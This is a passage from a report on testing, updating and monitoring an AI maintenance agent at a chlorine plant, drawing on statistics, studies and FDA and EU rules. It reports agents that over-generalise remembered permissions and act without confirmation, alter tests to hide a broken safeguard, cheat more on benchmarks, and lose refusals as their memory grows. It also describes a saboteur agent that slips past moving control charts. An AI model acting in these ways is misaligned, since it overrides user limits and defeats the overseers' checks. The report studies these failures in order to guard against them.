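|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 65 |
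| 80% | 100 | 214 |
| 85% | 360 | 745 |
| 87% | 950 | 1,930 |

The last row helps explain why Anthropic's early tests missed the harm from its word limits, which a later test measured as a drop of about 3%. A plant that runs 50 test tasks will not detect a drop that small.

The fixed baseline at least halves the work, but it is valid only while the old version still behaves as it did when the engineers measured it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed a security-related test the next. The paper's suspected cause is an unannounced change in the supplier's systems, though ordinary variation could also explain one failure. Engineers can remove most of this doubt by running both versions in the same week, in mixed order.

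The formula also assumes independent runs of similar difficulty. On a single coding task, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimated that about 21 runs of each version would be enough to detect one model upgrade, and that telling different agents apart would take 39 to 113. Repeating one task gives little information about performance on others, so the plant should spread its runs over many recorded faults and test both versions on the same ones.

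### Stopping early

If the new version fails eight of its first ten runs, engineers can skip the other 90 of a planned 100. But they can't apply an ordinary significance test after every few runs and stop when the result shows a drop in performance. Each test is another chance of a false alarm, and testing ten times can more than triple the false alarm rate. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) explains that classical tests assume a sampling plan fixed in advance, and instead uses the e-value, a statistic that stays valid whenever the tester stops.

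The oldest solution is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It keeps a running score of how much better the results fit a success rate of 80% than one of 90%. Each success lowers the score by ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.118, and each failure raises it by ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693, so one failure offsets nearly six successes. With the same error limits as before, the new version passes when the score falls to −2.25 and fails when it rises to 2.89. The test can therefore end after as few as 20 straight successes or five straight failures.

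The test takes about 54 runs on average if the true rate is 90% or 80%, roughly half as many as the fixed test. (Bhardwaj gives 34 for 80%, but the formula in the same paper gives about 54.) It takes longest, about 80 runs on average, when the true rate is near 85%, because the results don't consistently favor either rate. The engineers should set a maximum number of runs in advance and return "not enough evidence" if they reach it.

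A related method, from Wang, Zhu and colleagues' *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (2026), compares several candidate versions with the current program on the same tasks, in one shared random order, so each of the current program's results has to be collected only once. It uses earlier results to predict the new ones and tests only what the predictions miss. In six recorded series of prompt revisions, the method reached a decision after reading 19.4% of the possible scores on average, with no wrong verdicts. However, it stores one score for each candidate on each task, so its guarantee covers only those recorded scores. An agent whose score could change if it ran again still needs repeated runs.

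### What AgentAssay found

Bhardwaj tested AgentAssay with five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three scenarios: online shopping, customer support and writing code. The 7,605 trials cost $227. According to the abstract, sequential testing reduced the number of trials by 78%, and "behavioral fingerprinting" had 86% power to detect changes where pass/fail tests had none.

A behavioural fingerprint is a short list of numbers that describes how a run went, including which tools the agent used, how many steps it took, how long its answer was and whether it recovered from errors. The idea is reasonable because a pass/fail result leaves out most of what happened. If a new model stopped consulting the manual and relied on what it remembered from training, the maintenance agent might still give the right repair time in every test, but a fingerprint would show the missing tool call.

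The results section undermines the comparison. Every agent's success rate stayed at 100%, so the pass/fail tests were correct to detect no drop. Bhardwaj had not yet introduced deliberate regressions, but plans to do so in a later version of the paper. Without a known change, nobody can tell how many of the fingerprint's detections were false alarms. The paper also gives the 86% figure as 79% elsewhere.

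The unbroken successes also explain the 78% saving. The sequential test stopped after 22 trials every time, compared with 100 for the fixed test, because an agent that never fails passes in the fewest trials. Testing an agent that sometimes fails would save less, closer to half by the calculation above. Bhardwaj also reports a 100% saving for the full system, but that system analyses stored records of earlier runs and does not run the new version. Bhardwaj concedes that finding a regression requires new runs.

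A single author did this work, and the scenarios are small. The average trial used between about 100 and 560 tokens, or word fragments, which is less than a page of text. The three verdicts and Wald's test rest on established mathematics, not on these experiments. When a fingerprint changes, the plant could read some of the agent's records instead of rejecting a version that may only work differently.

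### What an average can hide

A new version of an agent can have a higher average success rate and still do worse on the tasks that matter most. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, 50 times each. On a test of following instructions, the average score rose by 1.9 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 did reliably better on 11.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 8.3%, by at least 20 points in each case. Even with 50 runs per model, the results for about a quarter of the questions on this test were inconclusive. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) describes the same pattern when people revise a prompt, where newly broken cases offset newly solved ones.

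Testing every task separately would reveal such losses, but with 50 tasks and 214 runs of each version per task, the plant would need 21,400 runs. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so these would cost more than $100,000. With a 5% false-alarm limit per task, about two or three tasks would also fail by chance even if nothing had changed, unless the engineers set a stricter limit for each. It is more practical to sort the tasks into a few groups by hazard, such as work orders, manual searches and alarm requests, and give each group its own verdict and margin.

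Programmers often save money by running only the tests that a change could affect. That is harder with an agent because, as *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out, a change does not directly show which test questions it affects. *CASPER* (2026) reports that 28 of 52 groups of test tasks regressed after a prompt edit that mainly changed a coding agent's instructions for submitting finished work, compared with 13 after a change of model. This is another reason for the plant to run the whole standard test set after a wording fix.

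### A frozen test set

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends a frozen suite, a small set of tests that covers the core tasks and previously observed failures. The suite runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt, the document search or a major part of the document collection changes. For the maintenance agent, it would include tests for common detector faults, the flat line at the top of the scale, the outdated manual and the tool timeout that looked like success.

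"Frozen" means that nobody edits an old case to suit a new version. Engineers can still add cases if they run the old version on them too. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, advise adding every incident that reveals a new kind of failure and confirming, before the fix goes live, that the enlarged set catches the failure. After a model update, they recommend first checking failures that someone had fixed by rewording the prompt, since the new model may respond differently to the wording.

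An agent can describe the same correct repair in many ways, so comparing its text with a stored answer would reject good work. Zhou instead checks whether the output breaks a constraint. A work order for detector 4 could pass if it names detector 4, cites the current manual and specifies no more than 90 minutes of suppression. An ordinary program can check these constraints in the tool calls.

How strictly a test should check format depends on who or what reads the output. When Xu and Wu moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points when the scorer ignored small differences in format. A technician wouldn't care about an extra line in a work order, but the alarm tool might reject a whole request because of one.

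A version of this method suits process control well. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), as in the OperAItor simulation, the language model can act on a fault only after a separate validator approves its proposal. The validator may use fixed rules, such as checking that a named valve exists, or a simulation that shows whether the cooling system can reach the proposed temperature. At every model update, engineers replay recorded faults and judge the new model by the validator's verdicts, even if its text differs from the old model's. Vyas and colleagues also keep the format of proposals fixed, because they expect an update to break the format more often than the reasoning.

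Replay is limited when an agent chooses its own queries, because a new version may request data that the recording doesn't contain. Suppose the recording contains 24 hours of readings from detector 4, and the new version requests a week of readings from detector 5. The engineers then need either the full database from that day or a simulation. Counting the run as a failure would penalise the new version for being more thorough.

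### Hidden tests

Engineers who adjust a prompt until every test passes may end up with a prompt that suits those tests and little else. Rehan (2026) measured this effect in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*. One coding agent turned a written specification into tests, and a second edited a prompt until the visible tests passed. The second agent never saw the hidden tests, which made up 30% to 60% of the total. Rehan then changed the specification, for instance by giving a customer service agent a way to flag abuse, and the second agent updated the prompt. A separate set of hidden tests checked whether the update had preserved the old behaviour.

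Rehan did this three times for each of four agents. The first version passed all the visible tests in 11 of 12 attempts, and those 11 passed 97% of the hidden tests on average. After the specification changed, 7 of 12 attempts succeeded. Those seven passed 78% of the hidden tests for the new specification and 97% of the tests for behaviour they had to preserve. In some unsuccessful attempts, each edit fixed one test and broke another.

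The 97% figure for preserved behaviour excludes the five updates that never passed their visible tests. This is partly fair, since nobody should release such an update, but it makes changing an agent look easier than it was. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every role, so the tests and the agent may share blind spots. An average is also the wrong standard for some tests. If the 3% that broke included the rule against silencing the only working alarm, the plant would have to reject the update.

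The pass rate fell from 100% on the visible tests to 78% on the hidden ones, which is a good reason to hold some tests back. At the plant, someone who doesn't write the agent's instructions could keep the hidden tests. Once an engineer has used a hidden test to repair the instructions, it becomes a visible test, and the plant needs a new hidden one.

Rehan also checked the tests by planting faults. A third coding agent rewrote the finished prompt to include a specific mistake, such as skipping an identity check, which should have made the visible tests fail. They usually did, but for an agent that handles computer incidents, they twice passed even though it no longer looked up the prescribed procedure. The plant can easily try this by deleting the sentence about second detectors from a copy of the agent's instructions. If the altered agent still passes every test, the test set probably lacks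 a case where that sentence matters.

### Changing one thing at a time

Badagi and colleagues distinguish between changing the model alone, changing the prompt alone, and changing both at once. All three need a full test, but a bad result is hard to explain when both have changed. They advise testing the new model with the existing prompt first, and changing the prompt only once that combination is stable.

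Following this order too strictly could reject a good upgrade if the new model needs new instructions. Suppose the plant tests all four combinations and gets these success rates:

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 88% |
| New model | 81% | 92% |

The new model does badly with the old instructions but well with the new ones. With about 200 runs of each combination, the difference between 90% and 88% could easily be chance, while the fall to 81% probably is not. The plant should base its decision on the combination it will use, which scored 92%, and use the other results to find causes.

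Going back to the old model is also worth testing. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which studied models that judge search results, found that reverting a successful upgrade can break more cases than the upgrade did.

### When the failure is rare

These sample sizes are large enough only for fairly common failures. Even after 3,000 runs without a dangerous action, the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous actions is about 1 in 1,000 runs, or ten a year at the plant. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 1 to 2 dangerous actions in 10,000 tasks between two versions would take about 257,000 runs of each.

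Targeted tests get more information from each run. Suppose a detector reads flat at the top of its scale in one task out of 500. Three thousand ordinary runs would include only about six such cases. If the engineers instead create 300 varied cases of this kind and the agent handles all of them safely, the upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is about 1%. Since the situation occurs in 1 in 500 tasks, the upper bound across all tasks is about one dangerous action of this kind in 50,000 tasks, or one in five years. The estimate depends on how often the situation occurs and how closely the test cases resemble it, and it does not cover hazards that nobody thought to test. Rehan suggests 50 runs without a failure for high-risk tests but, as with the timer's 50 trials, the true failure rate could still be about 6%.

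Fixed-rule safeguards have to cover much of the remaining risk. A new model doesn't affect the two-hour timer. The rule check needs more care because, although its code hasn't changed, the new agent may make dangerous requests that the old one never made. The engineers should therefore run the requests from the targeted tests through the check.

After that, the plant can introduce the new version in stages. Zhou suggests starting with a shadow deployment, in which the new version works on live tasks but nobody acts on its output. At 27 tasks a day, the maintenance agent would complete 214 tasks in eight days and 3,000 in about 16 weeks. A shadow deployment tests the agent on real faults, including ones the engineers would not have thought to test, but it can't show how technicians respond to the new work orders.

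A limited rollout can show that, and Zhou recommends deciding beforehand what would stop it. The plant might use the new version in one low-risk building and keep the old one everywhere else. A single request to silence the only working alarm in an occupied area would end the trial, even if the rule check blocked the request. For ordinary mistakes in work orders, the engineers could use Wald's test to decide when to stop.

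## Governing agents that learn or update themselves

The tests in a staged release describe the maintenance agent as it was that week. The agent then starts taking notes. After a year at the chlorine plant it might hold several hundred that shape its later tasks, although none of them went through ordinary change approval. (All figures for the plant in this section are illustrative.)

### Four ways to change after release

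An agent's behaviour can change after release through scheduled retraining, continuous learning, memory, or edits that the agent makes to its own instructions and tools. Retraining and continuous learning change the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. A reviewer can inspect different things for each kind of change.

| Way of changing | Example at the plant | What a reviewer can inspect |
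|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | Every six months, the supplier retrains the model on closed work orders | The new training data and the finished version, before it goes live |
| Continuous learning | The weights shift slightly after every task | The log of training data, saved copies of the weights, and test results for each copy, usually after the agent has already used them |
| Memory | The agent notes that detector 4 gives false alarms in wet weather | Every note, with its source and date |
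| Self-editing | The agent adds a line to its instructions or writes a script that closes duplicate work orders | Every changed line, before it takes effect if the agent needs permission |

Scheduled retraining produces a finished version that engineers can test like any other new model. Continuous learning is the hardest to review, because nobody can tell what a model has learned by reading its billions of weights. Notes and edited instructions are in plain language, so they look much easier to control.

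### What happened when agents updated themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) measured the safety of agents before and after they changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow. The tests of weight changes used models that set themselves coding problems and learned from solving them. Every model became less safe, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually in the two models tracked over 200 training steps. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

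Memory made an agent less safe in a similar way, without any change to the weights. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of programming tasks for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it learned. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before the tasks to 54.4% with those strategies in its context, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

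The decline can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the team asked the agent ten test questions every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. Ten questions are too few to measure the size of the collapse, but the refund recorded in the logs is a good explanation for it. A plant that tested its agent once a month could miss a change like this for weeks.

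Agents that edited their own tools and workflows did no better. In 25 test cases, agents could write a tool for a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive file, and then faced a similar task with a security risk. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of these second tasks ended unsafely. In the workflow test, a program rearranged a coding agent's steps to improve its scores, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow produced three answers and kept the best, which seemed harmless. But the selection step preferred detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request may also be the most harmful.

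The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (*Remembering More, Risking More*, 2026) found a similar problem with newer models and separated the effect of memory from other causes more carefully. They first ran an email agent on the mailbox of one employee of the energy company Enron. Violations such as leaked private information accumulated over time, even for an agent without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. A simple plot of violations over time would not have separated this effect from the effect of memory.

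So the team saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and put the same 40 test requests to each copy, without letting the agent store anything from the test. They counted a violation only if the agent had answered the same request safely without memory and the team could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. For simulated office assistants at a medical practice and a university, the violation rate reached 30% to 50% with memory systems that searched widely through old material, and stayed at about 10% to 20% with a system that kept only recent material. The team chose requests likely to cause trouble, so these are not rates to expect in ordinary use.

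They also tested agents that work directly on a user's computer. They gave each agent a note describing a routine that would expose a password, and surrounded the note with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless work history. Violations rose with the amount of history in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent pointed out the problem. Adding to an agent's memory can therefore be hazardous even when every added entry is harmless.

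### Why reading the notes is not enough

A technician clearing out duplicate work orders at the chlorine plant might tell the agent to stop asking for confirmation. The agent might note that the technician "does not want to be asked" and, months later, silence an alarm without asking. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of mistake. Agents carried out 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, while a simulated user told them to stop asking for confirmation. The agents wrote their own notes and then, in a new session, faced 300 simulated high-stakes tasks that required asking the user or running a check before acting.

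Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet acted unsafely in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than what the user had said.

A reviewer who reads the notes to catch broad ones may still miss risky ones, because the breadth of a note did not reliably predict how often the agent then acted unsafely. Agents given the full transcript of the chore instead of a note still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of runs, so an agent can apply a narrow permission too widely even when it has an accurate record of it.

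Another of the team's experiments is uncomfortably close to the plant's work. Agents first repaired outdated software tests, where changing the test was correct. They then faced 50 cases in which the test was correct and the safeguard it checked was broken. After ten repair sessions, in 82% of runs, Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer revealed the fault, compared with 3% without memory. On a separate benchmark where an agent can pass only by cheating, notes from the repairs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%.

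Better models won't necessarily solve this. The newer Sonnet and Opus models cheated more with memory than the older ones did. Fable 5, the strongest model tested, barely changed on that benchmark. However, after users complained about overly lenient feedback, its notes led it to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments, up from at most 4%. Liang and colleagues tested mostly Claude models, in scenarios designed to reveal harm, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday use. But the mechanism doesn't require an attacker, so a filter for malicious text would find nothing to remove.

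Warning the agent about its memory helps somewhat. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, still far above the original 0.6%. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tests agents whose memory already contains misleading entries. Safety instructions reduced the rate of unsafe behaviour in the first round from 76.2% to 55.5% when agents answered questions, but did not help when they carried out workflows.

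### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

Medical device manufacturers faced the question of planned change before agent developers did, because they wanted to retrain their software without applying for permission each time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can now approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device, and the manufacturer may then make the changes listed in the plan without a new application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) recommends that a plan have three parts, which FDA staff explain in the webinar FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025).

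The first part describes the planned modifications. Each must be specific enough to test, and the plan should list only a few. The manufacturer states whether each change happens automatically or by hand, and whether it reaches every device or only some. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting the same kind of input from a new source, and using the device in a subgroup of the patients for whom the FDA authorised it.

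The second part is the protocol for making and testing the changes. For each modification, the manufacturer sets out how it will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate the result against criteria fixed in advance, and deliver the update. A table links every modification to the methods that apply to it, so a reviewer can see if any modification has no test.

The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The manufacturer compares each modified version with the unmodified device so that small losses don't add up unnoticed over many updates.

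The FDA's example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows retraining to make detection faster, as long as accuracy stays above a set level. If retraining makes processing 20% faster and accuracy stays above that level, the manufacturer can release the update. Using the system with a different dose of the imaging drug would need a new application, because the plan does not mention doses and the change could affect safety.

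A change to the device's intended use also falls outside any plan, as does a listed change that misses its performance criteria or skips a step of the protocol. In most such cases, the manufacturer will have to apply again.

The FDA does not rule out automatic updates, but advises manufacturers to set clear boundaries on how far the updates can go. For an agent with a memory, these boundaries matter more than a list of planned changes, because nobody can predict what notes the agent will save next year. Engineers can only specify what kinds of notes are allowed and how to test them.

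### Europe's draft rule for drug factories

In July 2025, European regulators proposed stricter rules for AI in drug manufacturing in a draft of Annex 22 to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). The draft covers AI in critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Models in these uses must be static, with parameters that do not change during use, and deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. Generative AI and language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". They may do less critical work if a qualified person checks that the output is suitable.

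Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, explains that validation depends on stability, because past tests are good evidence of future behavior only if the system stays much the same. That assumption is hard to rely on with a language model, since its answers vary and its supplier can change it remotely. The buyer usually can't show that the test cases were absent from the model's training data. A high confidence score means that the wording was probable, not that it was true.

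Drapeau does not think this justifies sorting models by type. Factories already manage human variability by qualifying each person for a particular task. Drapeau would qualify each combination of person, system, version and use, and reassess it when any of the four changes.

A second objection is that a model can go wrong without changing. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a tool that rated the risk of manufacturing problems. The company used it at a packaging site, although it had learned from a sterile production site. It didn't find the words it had learned to look for, such as "sterile", so it rated every problem at the packaging site medium or low. The reviewers approved each rating because it looked reasonable by itself.

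An agent's behavior can also change while its parameters stay frozen. The coding agent that stopped refusing nearly half of its harmful requests had the same weights before and after. If the draft's test for a static model applied only to parameters, an agent like that would pass, which is a good reason to count the memory as part of the system.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) received about 1,300 comments on the draft. In the interview *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026), the chair of EMA's inspectors' group says the drafters were considering whether to judge a model by its impact and risks instead of by whether it is deterministic. EMA then held a workshop, with open presentations on 30 June 2026 and a closed session for the drafters on 1 July. EMA's *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development*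 lists the questions put to experts, including how safeguards can stay effective when the underlying model changes and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI whatever the safeguards. According to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), speakers from industry bodies were to lead all six topics, so the case for relaxing the rule was well represented.

The workshop shows EMA is reconsidering the exclusion, but its published position has not changed. In early November 2026, Annex 22 was still a consultation draft, and EMA had said it expected a final text by the end of the year. If the chlorine plant applied the draft's reasoning, its agent could write work orders for technicians to check but could not request alarm suppression.

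### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is closer to the FDA's approach. Providers must show that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements before selling it, and again after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires providers to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased output becomes its later input. An agent that learns from its own notes is a clear example of a system exposed to this risk.

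The European exception may involve less outside scrutiny. The FDA reviews a change control plan before it takes effect, but under the AI Act the providers of many high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves, so a vague plan could go unchallenged until something goes wrong.

As passed in 2024, the Act applies these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already had their own safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check which version is in force before relying on either set of dates.

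### A plan for the maintenance agent's memory

The FDA's three parts suit the maintenance agent's memory well. A short plan could read as follows.

**Planned modifications**

- The agent may store facts about a named detector, such as the date of a repair, the part replaced and the time taken. It may also propose lessons, such as "check the cable before ordering a new sensor".
- It may not store permissions, preferences about confirmation, or any rule on when to silence an alarm. Those belong in its instructions, which only people can change.
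- Each note has fixed fields for the detector, the source, the date and the situation in which it applies. The memory holds at most 200 notes.
- Facts expire after 90 days and lessons after 180, unless a technician renews them. All notes on a detector expire when the plant replaces it.

**Protocol**

- A fact takes effect at once if it matches a closed work order. A lesson waits in a separate file until the monthly test.
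- For the test, engineers copy the memory, add the waiting lessons, and run a fixed set of 300 cases without letting the agent store anything. Many of the cases are alarm requests that have nothing to do with the lessons.
- One request to silence the only working alarm in an occupied area is enough to reject the batch.
- The plant returns to the last copy that passed if the live agent makes such a request, if a forbidden kind of note appears, or if someone finds that a note came from a planted instruction. Notes written since then go back to the waiting file.
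- A new model version starts with an empty memory until the old notes have passed the test with it.

**Impact assessment**

- Each month, engineers compare the agent with and without its memory on the same cases. If the notes do not lead to better diagnoses or fewer wasted trips, the plant switches the memory off.

The field for the situation addresses notes that are too broad, and the unrelated alarm cases address agents that apply narrow notes too widely. The limit of 200 is a guess, but some limit makes sense because notes that are harmless individually can cause trouble in large numbers. Testing lessons in batches also checks how they work together.

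Expiry dates matter most when the agent has no other source for a fact. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) tested four small models with outdated memories. When the memory was their only source, the models gave the outdated answer 92% to 100% of the time. When they could also get the answer from a reliable tool, only the smallest model followed the memory, and it did so 19% of the time. The live reading that the alarm tool takes before silencing a detector is therefore a better safeguard than any rule about notes.

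The plant could also check notes as the agent retrieves them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines a request and the retrieved notes before the agent answers. It caught 97% to 98% of the cases that led to violations, but its other scores imply that roughly half of its warnings were false. So many false warnings would be a nuisance if every warning went to a technician, but they are more tolerable if the agent just repeats the task without its notes.

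The plan does not cover the agent's edits to its own instructions and tools. The agent may propose an edit, which then goes through the same change approval as an engineer's request. Reviewers should be especially wary of external tools. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects, the best of six models rejected only 7% of the projects. Even when directly instructed to check for safety, it rejected only 69%.

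### Freezing the agent or bounding the change

Freezing an agent keeps its test results valid for longer, but the agent stops improving. *MemGuard* (2026) reports that over long series of web tasks, agents with memory gradually outperformed agents without it, and the lead was clearer when the memory also stored a checker's verdicts. A frozen maintenance agent would repeat the same misdiagnosis of detector 4 every rainy week until an engineer changed its instructions. It would also become outdated as the plant replaced equipment, unless it took every fact from live records.

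Bounding the change by testing costs money and still leaves some risk. If the agent proposed 20 lessons a month, testing each on 300 cases would take 6,000 runs. At the $5 to $15 per run that Bhardwaj estimated for complex agents, those runs would cost $30,000 to $90,000 a month, far more than most tips about cables are worth. Testing all 20 as one batch would cost $1,500 to $4,500, plus the work of finding the bad lesson when a batch fails. Even after 300 safe runs, the failure rate could be about 1%, and a fact that takes effect between tests could still mislead the agent.

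The two positions therefore suit different parts of the same agent. A wrong note about a spare part wastes a trip, and a technician can delete the note in a minute, so bounded learning is reasonable there. A wrong lesson about alarms, however, could leave people near a leak with no warning. Continuously updating the model's weights is a poor choice for either job because nobody can remove a single bad lesson from the model.

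The plant could keep the agent's notes out of alarm decisions by having the agent make alarm requests in a fresh session. That session would receive only the fixed instructions, the fault report, the live reading and the work order that a technician has accepted. The agent would then lack whatever it had learned about false alarms in wet weather, and the technician would have to supply it. A bad note could still affect the alarm decision through a misleading work order, so the technician has to check the work order properly before accepting it.

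## Monitoring a running agent

An agent can get worse in use even if it never learns anything. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an agent's model, tools, documents and users' requests can all change after the release tests. The chlorine plant therefore has to keep measuring the agent's performance while it works.

Suppose technicians mark every task in which the maintenance agent made a mistake, such as a wrong diagnosis or a wrong part. The agent handles about 200 tasks a week and gets 4% of them wrong, or eight in an average week. All figures for the plant in this section are illustrative. One week there are 12 mistakes, and the agent's owner has to decide whether something has changed or the increase was due to chance.

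### Why reacting to every mistake backfires

Walter Shewhart, who drew the first control chart, distinguished two sources of variation. Common causes are the many small influences that are always present, such as which detectors happen to fail that week. A special cause is something new, such as an outdated manual in the document search. Shraim's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* describes two mistakes: treating ordinary variation as a special cause, which is known as tampering, and overlooking a special cause because it looks ordinary.

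SPC for Excel's *Over-controlling a Process* (2006) describes a chemical company that dried plastic resin to a target of 0.2% moisture. An operator took a sample every two hours and turned the heat up if the resin was too wet or down if it was too dry. These adjustments increased the variation in moisture. If one reading is too high by chance and the operator corrects for it fully, the next batch starts too low by the same amount and adds a chance deviation of its own. Every result then contains two random deviations instead of one, which doubles the variance.

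W. Edwards Deming dropped marbles through a funnel at a target and moved the funnel after each drop to show that such adjustments can increase variation. Shraim repeated the demonstration with students and a catapult. When the students adjusted the catapult to hit a mark at 80 inches, the distances varied more than when they left it alone. The distances varied much less once they kept the catapult from moving and agreed on one way to launch it.

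With an agent, tampering usually means editing the instructions after each mistake. If the owner adds a sentence after the week with 12 mistakes, the next week will probably be better anyway, and the owner will credit the new sentence. After a year the instructions might contain 50 such sentences. Anthropic's experience with Claude Code shows that even one added instruction can do harm that weeks of testing miss.

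A 4% error rate can be stable and still be unacceptable. As Deming wrote, "A process may be stable, yet turn out faulty items and mistakes." If the rate is too high, the engineers should study many mistakes together and change the design. Some mistakes are too dangerous for the plant to wait for a pattern. The plant should look into even a single request to silence the only working alarm in an occupied area, and may stop the agent while it does. Investigating the request and stopping the agent are not tampering, because neither changes how the agent works.

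### A control chart for the maintenance agent

The chart plots the share of tasks with mistakes each week. Its centre line is the normal rate, and its limits are a chosen multiple of the standard error above and below that line, as SAS's *PCHART Statement* explains. The usual multiple is three, so the upper limit is

4% + 3 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 200) ≈ 8.2%

In a week with 200 tasks, 17 mistakes (8.5%) exceed the limit and give a signal, but 12 or even 16 (8.0%) do not. If the agent hasn't changed, 17 or more mistakes occur in about one week out of 330, which is one false alarm about every six years. In a holiday week with only 100 tasks, the limit rises to 9.9%.

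The lower limit would be below zero, so the chart can't flag a week with suspiciously few mistakes. The owner should watch for one anyway. If the true rate is 4%, the chance of a week with no mistakes is about 1 in 3,500, so a much more likely explanation is that technicians have stopped marking them.

If the error rate doubles to 8%, the chart takes just over two weeks on average to signal. If the rate rises only to 6%, the average is between ten and eleven weeks, and by then the agent has made about 40 extra mistakes.

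### Cumulative sums for slow drift

The chart is slow to catch small shifts because it judges each week separately. Five slightly bad weeks in a row count for nothing if none of them crosses the limit. A cumulative-sum chart adds the weeks together. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), which uses a version of it to detect drift in image-recognition software, credits the method to a 1954 paper by Page. For the maintenance agent, the rule could be

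new sum = old sum + this week's mistakes − 10, or zero if the result is negative

Ten is halfway between the normal eight mistakes and the 12 that the owner wants to detect. While the agent works normally, an average week subtracts two and the sum stays near zero. At 12 mistakes a week, the sum grows by two a week on average. A sum of 10 or more gives a signal.

| Week | Mistakes | Sum |
|---|---|---|
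| 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 2 | 13 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 14 | 7 |
| 5 | 12 | 9 |
| 6 | 13 | 12 |

No week comes close to 17 mistakes, but the sum gives a signal in week 6. This rule takes about six weeks on average to detect a rise to 6%, and it gives false alarms slightly less often than the ordinary chart.

The advantage holds only for small shifts. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a typical cumulative-sum chart needs about 10 samples to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 44 for an ordinary chart of single measurements. For a shift of three standard deviations, the ordinary chart is slightly faster. Many plants therefore run both. For the maintenance agent, running both would give one false alarm every three or four years.

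### When the normal rate moves

Both charts compare the agent with a fixed baseline, which is a problem if the agent learns. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that answered questions, asked one another for answers and remembered what they heard. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions kept changing. A chart with fixed limits gave repeated false alarms as the agents kept up with the changes, while one that recalculated its limits from the latest 200 rounds gave few.

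They then turned one agent into a saboteur that increasingly replied with a stock phrase instead of an answer. The moving chart easily caught the change when it took 10 rounds. When it took 800 rounds, the chart's limits drifted along with the sabotage and the chart mostly missed it, while the other agents' accuracy slowly declined. Helm and colleagues also prove that a saboteur can shift the group's behaviour by up to a certain amount without setting off an alarm on any moving chart of this kind. They suspect, but have not proved, that every monitor must either give false alarms when agents learn or miss slow sabotage.

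The fixed baseline is the better choice for the chlorine plant. It will give some false alarms when the agent improves or its work changes, but an engineer can explain these alarms and reset the baseline through the ordinary change procedure. A baseline that resets itself would let a slow decline pass without anyone approving it.

### What breaks the chart

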